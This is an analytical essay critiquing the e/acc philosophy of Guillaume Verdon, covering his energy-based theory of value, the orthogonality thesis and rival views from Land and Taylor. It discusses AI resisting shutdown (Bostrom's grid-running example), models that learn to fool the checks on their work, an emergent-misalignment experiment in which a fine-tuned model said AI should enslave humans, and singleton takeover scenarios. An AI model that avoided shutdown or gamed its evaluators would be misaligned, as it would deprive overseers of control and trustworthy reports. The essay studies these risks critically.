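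Verdon argues that people who maximise the pleasure signal end up with slot machines, endless short videos or, at the extreme, wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's reward system directly. A wireheader feels wonderful for a while but stops doing anything useful and decays. Verdon also complains that counting pleasure and pain leads to a "strange obsession" with the suffering of farmed shrimp. Energy is physical, and he told Fridman that it "cannot be gamed", whereas GDP depends on a currency whose value changes. Some critics find this view too little concerned with human beings. He answers that people also scolded Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre, a comparison the manifesto makes too. He thinks a moral measure that doesn't depend on biology will be useful once people seriously debate whether machines are conscious.

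The worry about wireheading is a good one. Many philosophers reject hedonism because they would not want to spend their lives in a machine that fed them pleasant illusions. They mostly conclude that other things matter too, such as friendship, knowledge, achievement or getting what one wants, which gives little support to measuring value in joules. A hedonist can also share Verdon's particular complaint that wireheading causes decay and death, because death ends pleasure.

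Calling pleasure a noisy estimator assumes that persistence is the thing worth estimating. One could equally say that a long life is a noisy estimator of a happy one, and that people want more years because of what they expect to do and feel in them. The origin of a feeling also doesn't settle its worth. Parents' love for their children presumably evolved because it kept children alive, but parents who learn this do not love their children any less, or think they should. Similarly, the pain of a patient in the last days of an incurable illness has no further value as a signal about her survival, but it is still an excellent reason to give her morphine.

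Verdon is right that energy is easier to measure than suffering, but that doesn't make it a good measure of value. Weight is easy to measure too, and nobody thinks a heavier civilisation is a better one. Energy use is also easy to inflate. A government could build a gigawatt power station in a desert to power only electric heaters, and its energy statistics would rise by a gigawatt. Verdon would presumably exclude the heaters because he wants energy used for the "sustenance and growth" of civilisation. But then somebody has to judge which uses sustain civilisation, and they can't do that by measuring energy alone.

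The comparison with Galileo doesn't hold either. Astronomers accepted that the Earth moves because this explained what they saw, including the phases of Venus. It is hard to think of an observation that would show joules to be a better standard of value than happiness. Under hedonism, the pain of any creature that can feel matters, so the view is not especially centred on humans. This is why some effective altruists worry about shrimp. A machine's pain would matter too if machines could feel any.

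Verdon briefly makes a better argument in the Fridman interview, where he says that a larger civilisation could support more people and that we have a responsibility to those future humans. Many utilitarians would agree. But the argument works only if those people have lives worth living, so it makes energy a means to good lives, which Verdon's measure leaves out.

### Five goals that come apart

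Even someone who accepts Verdon's approach has to decide which of his goals to maximise: entropy, captured energy, persistence, intelligence or consciousness. He treats them as parts of one process, but two hypothetical civilisations show how far they can diverge. The frugal one uses about as much power as humanity does now, but its computers yield ten thousand times as much intelligence per watt as today's, the gain Verdon hopes for from his own hardware. The wasteful one uses a thousand times as much power as humanity does now, with today's computers.

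| | Frugal | Wasteful |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 terawatts | 20,000 terawatts |
| Lifetime | 1 million years | 10,000 years |
| Energy captured in total | 20 million terawatt-years | 200 million terawatt-years |
| Intelligence at any time (power × intelligence per watt, with today's computers as 1) | 200,000 | 20,000 |

The wasteful civilisation captures ten times as much energy in total. The frugal one lasts a hundred times as long and, by Verdon's own formula, is ten times as intelligent at any moment. Choosing between them requires deciding whether total energy, lifespan or intelligence matters most.

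Capturing energy also differs from producing entropy. Engineers who fill a reservoir behind a dam capture energy without yet dissipating it. If they then release the water without running it through the turbines, they produce entropy but get no use from the water. Black holes are the largest producers of entropy, but they supply no one with energy.

Persistence does not require intelligence. Cyanobacteria have lasted for more than two billion years, and *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000. A stable tyranny might also outlast a free society. Verdon said of a regime that used AI to control everyone's thoughts, "I would rather die than let that outcome happen". He expects such a regime to stagnate and perish, so he sees no conflict between this judgement and his measure of value. If the regime lasted, its durability would count in its favour by his measure, though I suspect few of his followers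 would see it that way.

Intelligence may also exist without consciousness. Verdon spoke to Fridman of the "preciousness of consciousness", and the manifesto asserts, without argument, that unconscious "zombie" intelligences will be at an evolutionary disadvantage. But a computer might design fusion reactors brilliantly without experiencing anything, and if experience uses energy, competition would favour computers without it.

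Verdon could say that the five usually go together, and perhaps they have over much of the history of life. But he objects to hedonism because pleasure, which normally tracks survival, stops doing so when people maximise it. Energy capture could fail as a guide to persistence in the same way, as in the example of the wasteful civilisation.

The conflict is sharpest over endless growth. *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?* (Tushnet, 2026) quotes a calculation from the science writer Adam Becker's 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. If energy use kept growing at its present rate, in 3,700 years humanity would need the output of every star in the observable universe. Becker was answering Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who fears that a civilisation will stagnate if it stops increasing its energy use.

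The figure is easy to check roughly. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the stars in the observable universe give off about 10⁴⁸ watts. If humanity's energy use grew by 2.2 percent a year, it would reach the stars' output in about 3,700 years. If the estimate for the stars were wrong by a factor of ten, the date would move by only about a century. At the same growth rate, energy use would match the output of the Milky Way, around 10³⁷ watts, in about 2,500 years, although light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

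Verdon accepts that the speed of light limits growth, but he also told Fridman that "the options are to grow or die". If that were true of energy use, every civilisation would die within a few thousand years of starting to grow at our pace. To last a million years, a civilisation has to spend nearly all of them growing far more slowly, or not at all.

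## Whether the view denies the orthogonality thesis

Physics can't supply a standard of value. That would matter less if people could rely on very intelligent machines to find a good one, but the orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence alone doesn't ensure they will. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the thesis in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), which describes intelligence and final goals as two axes along which possible agents can vary freely. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so an agent can be very intelligent without being wise or kind.

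The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe. It might understand human morality very well, as a historian can understand a religion without believing in it, and it would use that understanding to get more paperclips.

Bostrom adds that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as surviving, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. A paperclip maximiser and a machine designed to cure cancer would both have a use for power stations. The two machines would therefore score similarly on captured energy, Verdon's preferred measure.

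People who argue about orthogonality often have different claims in mind:

- **Possibility:** a highly intelligent mind with a worthless or harmful final goal could exist.
- **Ease:** such a mind is about as easy to build as an equally intelligent one with good goals.
- **Survival:** such a mind would hold its own in competition with others.

Bostrom's thesis is the claim about possibility. Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended a version of the claim about ease, which says that giving a mind a particular goal makes it no harder to build, apart from the difficulty of working out how to achieve that goal. If thermodynamic selection works as e/acc supposes, it bears directly only on survival. Something can be possible and arise easily but still not last, as with the dodo, which died out within a century of its first contact with sailors and their animals.

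### Three readings of Verdon

Verdon doesn't mention the orthogonality thesis in the manifesto or in the 2026 interview with Manifold, even in the parts about AI doom and a pause. Critics who say he rejects it are interpreting him, and his statements support at least three interpretations.

On one reading, he thinks selection ensures that advanced minds have worthwhile goals. The main evidence for this reading is beff and bayeslord's claim that conscious intelligences will outcompete "zombie" ones. A defender can point out that consciousness did evolve in animals, presumably because it was useful. But what was useful to brains made of neurons may not be useful to computers, just as airliners don't need flapping wings. And a conscious mind can still be cruel or obsessed with paperclips, so even if the claim about zombies is true, it shows only that someone will be there to experience the future.

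The 2026 interview provides little evidence that the view denies the orthogonality thesis. In it, Verdon objects to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, because intelligence "creates more order rather than chaos". He then adds, "Of course, you can use it for chaos," and recommends better AI as the remedy. If intelligence reliably improved a machine's goals, a sufficiently intelligent machine would refuse to be used for chaos, but he doesn't suggest that it would.

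In December 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that he and Verdon did not seem to disagree about which actions would lead to which outcomes, so it was unclear what they would debate. Mowshowitz agreed that month, and thought the only difference was that Yudkowsky called the outcome terrible and Verdon called it good. On this reading, Verdon accepts that AI may not share human values, and doesn't mind. The manifesto professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". In a post that Reason quotes, Verdon mocks the AI laboratories for building "an artificial god in the human image". Speaking of machines that leave humanity behind, he still said in 2026 that "anything that can happen will happen".

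On this reading, Verdon is an unlikely opponent of orthogonality. He and Yudkowsky are both intelligent and have both thought about AI for years, yet they want very different futures, as one would expect if intelligence does not determine final goals.

But it also makes him seem more consistent than he is. Soon after Forbes revealed his identity, he debated Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company. Mowshowitz's notes, *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, describe Verdon as switching between reasonable claims and much stronger ones, and record that he briefly admitted that free energy and growth are not his only terminal values (final goals). *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate* recounts an exchange in which Verdon said that e/acc was about maximising free energy. Leahy asked whether e/acc should then aim to "collapse the false vacuum", a hypothetical event in which space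 drops to a lower energy state and destroys everything in its path. The piece considers the question to be in bad faith. Verdon could easily answer that nobody would survive to use the energy, but that answer requires him to care about whether people survive as well as about free energy.

He appealed to ordinary human values again in 2026. He told Manifold that suffering is "not even an objective thing" from the standpoint of physics, but within a few minutes he objected that his critics' policies would cause "a lot of suffering". Somebody who cared only about energy would have no reason to raise that objection.

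The third reading is that markets and dispersed power will align AI well enough. One defender of e/acc called it an "alignment by default" philosophy for this reason, arguing that exterminating humanity would be an economic loss. Verdon makes a similar argument in the 2026 interview. He says that humans aren't reliably aligned with one another either, but they get along because trade gives selfish people reasons to serve each other, which he calls "emergent altruism". He thinks the same arrangement can include machines.

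He also thinks that people who fear AI are projecting human greed onto it. He says current models have "little to no interest in self-persistence" and compares them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and works from notes. He says that if machines come to want to persist, a subculture that wants to unplug them and bomb their data centres will turn them into enemies. So he wants alignment to run in both directions, with human culture also adapting to the "persistence of machines".

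But Bostrom's argument applies even to machines without animal urges. A system whose job is to keep a power grid running has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't run the grid once it is off. A promise never to unplug machines wouldn't remove every conflict either, since people and machines might still need the same land or electricity for different purposes.

This reading fits the 2026 interview best, though when the conversation turns to the far future, Verdon falls back on saying he is at peace with whatever happens. The reading also commits him to orthogonality as a claim about possibility. The tyranny he fears is run by a singleton AI, a single system with decisive control over the world, that acts "like a parasite on the people", so he must think a highly intelligent machine could have terrible goals.

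### People who do deny it

The manifesto takes the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence from the British philosopher Nick Land, who openly argues against the orthogonality thesis. Verdon calls himself "Landian", but he explains that he means Land's view of capitalism. He doesn't mention Land's view of goals.

In his post on the "will-to-think", Land reworks a story of Yudkowsky's. In the original, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the killings and opposes them. Land's pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it may also change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land thinks refusing this pill is self-defeating, and asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing.

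Gandhi has more than two options, though. He could look for a slower way to become more intelligent that puts less of his character at risk, or first try to work out which changes in his values would be improvements. It also matters whether he is trusting intelligence to provide knowledge or good intentions. People trust a brilliant toxicologist to know which mushrooms are deadly, but they would still want to know her intentions before eating food she had prepared.

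Land also argues that a mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete minds that use theirs for anything else, so the pursuit of intelligence is the only goal that lasts in the long run. He could be right about which goals survive without showing that paperclip maximisers are impossible or hard to build.

In the 2026 podcast *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, Shapira drew out a version of the same view from his guest, who goes by Lumpenspace online. Lumpenspace said that he doesn't believe in orthogonality and doesn't "care much about thermodynamics" either. He pointed to an ant, a mouse, a cat and a person, and said each is more interested than the last in increasing its own intelligence.

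The line-up of four animals is weak evidence. They all share one evolutionary history, and people mostly use their intelligence for other things, such as careers, arguments and puzzles. Bostrom's thesis also predicts that intelligent agents will often want to become more intelligent, because intelligence helps with almost any goal.

When Shapira asked whether intelligence tends towards morality, Lumpenspace said no several times. He predicts only that a superintelligence won't have "boring" goals, and accepts that its world might look horrible to us. He puts the chance of a universe without value at close to zero, but the chance of one without biological humans at perhaps 30 percent. So someone can reject the orthogonality thesis and still think humanity is in serious danger.

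Lumpenspace defends this outcome by saying he is glad that *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, never managed to align its successors. The manifesto argues similarly that higher intelligence would never have emerged if every species had feared "evolutionary forks from itself". The argument has some appeal, because few people wish that evolution had stopped three million years ago, but those judging are the descendants who benefited. Shapira replied that values can change while keeping some continuity, and guessed that at least 20 percent of all humans who have ever lived would approve of modern life overall if they heard a full description of it. This figure gives a sense of how much continuity he would want from a successor.

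Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a position between Land's and Bostrom's that she calls the obliqueness thesis. She objects to orthogonality because learning can change what a goal means. Someone who wants above all to save souls but later concludes that souls don't exist has to reinterpret the goal or drop it. Becoming more intelligent involves many such discoveries, so goals can't stay wholly independent of intelligence.

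Taylor argues, against Land, that two equally intelligent minds could have different values. Under the standard theory of rational choice, agents must update their beliefs and pursue their preferences consistently, but they can differ in what they prefer and in their starting beliefs about questions no evidence can settle. Taylor suspects that superintelligences may share some convergent morality, but that it would not give humans particular importance. Alignment is also harder on her view, because a machine that starts with the right goals might reinterpret them as it learns.

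### What competition would reward

Land's argument from competition has a gap, because competition penalises pursuing a goal too early far more than it penalises having the goal. A machine civilisation that reinvests its whole surplus might grow by 2 percent a year, while one that spends a tenth of its surplus on paperclips grows by 1.8 percent. If they start equal, the second will be about a seventh of the size of the first after a thousand years. But a patient paperclip maximiser would make no paperclips until the competition was over, and would grow as fast as any rival in the meantime.

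A supporter of Land could answer that even an unused goal takes resources to store and check, so agents without one would eventually outcompete those that have one. They might, but the winners would be machines that pursue growth and have no further purpose, so there would still be reason to worry.

Verdon's case for variance rests on Fisher's theorem, which the manifesto states too loosely. The theorem concerns only *additive genetic* variance, roughly the variation that offspring reliably inherit. If two firms differ in profits only because a storm hit one of them, selection has no inherited difference to act on. The theorem also leaves out changes in the environment, so a population's average fitness can fall while selection is pushing it up.

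Fitness here means success in leaving descendants, and a miserable animal can still leave many. By this measure, the chicken is one of the most successful birds in history, with more than 20 billion alive today, mostly on farms.

The same could happen to people. Suppose half of the AI systems in an economy look after people and grow by 3 percent a year, while the other half ignore them and grow by 4 percent. The average growth rate starts at 3.5 percent and rises towards 4, in line with the theorem. After 500 years, the systems that look after people make up less than 1 percent of the total. The variance in growth rates has fallen by about 97 percent, because selection reduces variance unless something keeps adding more.

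In an exchange on X in July 2026, Verdon argued that physics makes a singleton AI far from optimal. A commentator on AI who posts as roon replied that one superior replicator could take nearly everything. Verdon answered that variance protects a system against change.

The history of life partly supports both views. All known life descends from a common ancestor whose rivals left no surviving descendants, so a single lineage can displace all its rivals. But that lineage then split into millions of species, many of which survived disasters that killed others. Verdon objects that central authorities see too little of a complex system. This may also apply to a singleton, though a singleton could run many competing experiments internally, as a large company runs several laboratories. Even a singleton that adapts badly might last for centuries before anything exposes the weakness.

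Whether one system could pull so far ahead depends partly on how AI grows. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that if all AI systems grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader and the rest stays the same. With faster-than-exponential growth, a small lead widens. Suppose each system's growth is proportional to the square of its size, and the leader starts twice as large as its rival. When the leader has grown fivefold, it is six times as large as the rival, and after tenfold growth it is eleven times as large. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by a hundred, because it lets whoever makes it find the next improvements first.

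### What this means for alignment

The claim about ease matters most to the people who build AI, and selection over centuries is weak evidence about it. Recent experiments are more useful. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model did not do this, so its general ability had not been enough to keep its goals good through further training.

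The result is also encouraging, because if bad behaviour in one narrow task spreads to others, good behaviour may spread too. But developers would still have to train the good behaviour. *Utility Engineering*, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), found that more capable models had more consistent preferences, but some of these were unfair, such as valuing lives in some countries above lives in others.

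David Dalrymple, who used to work on mathematical proofs of AI safety, is more hopeful. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026) reports that he now puts the chance of doom at 5 percent. He thinks the outcome depends crucially on whether aligned AI systems can recognise shared notions of good and band together in defence. He still worries about training that rewards models for fooling whatever checks their work. His hope therefore depends on AI systems that are already aligned, and he doesn't expect competition alone to produce them.

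Markets do some of what Verdon expects of them. Customers avoid an AI model that deletes their files, so its maker has a strong reason to fix it. Markets are worse at correcting faults that users can't see, or that users enjoy, such as flattery. Trade also protects people only while they have something to offer. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, because tractors replaced them, which required no hostility toward the animals. Humans may well do better, because they own property and vote. But they would then depend on machines continuing to respect the law, which no market guarantees.

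Buterin's alternative, d/acc (defensive or decentralised acceleration), also favours faster progress but prioritises technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines and secure software. He and Verdon debated the two positions in March 2026, in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). The central question was whether anyone can steer acceleration at all.

Although Verdon calls progress inevitable, he wants to steer it. He supports open-source models, a personal AI that each person owns, and a "Second Amendment" right to computing power, all to prevent one group from dominating the rest. This plan depends on alignment, because a personal AI disperses power among people only if it does what its owner wants. If personal AIs have goals of their own, distributing them widely gives power to the AIs rather than to their owners.
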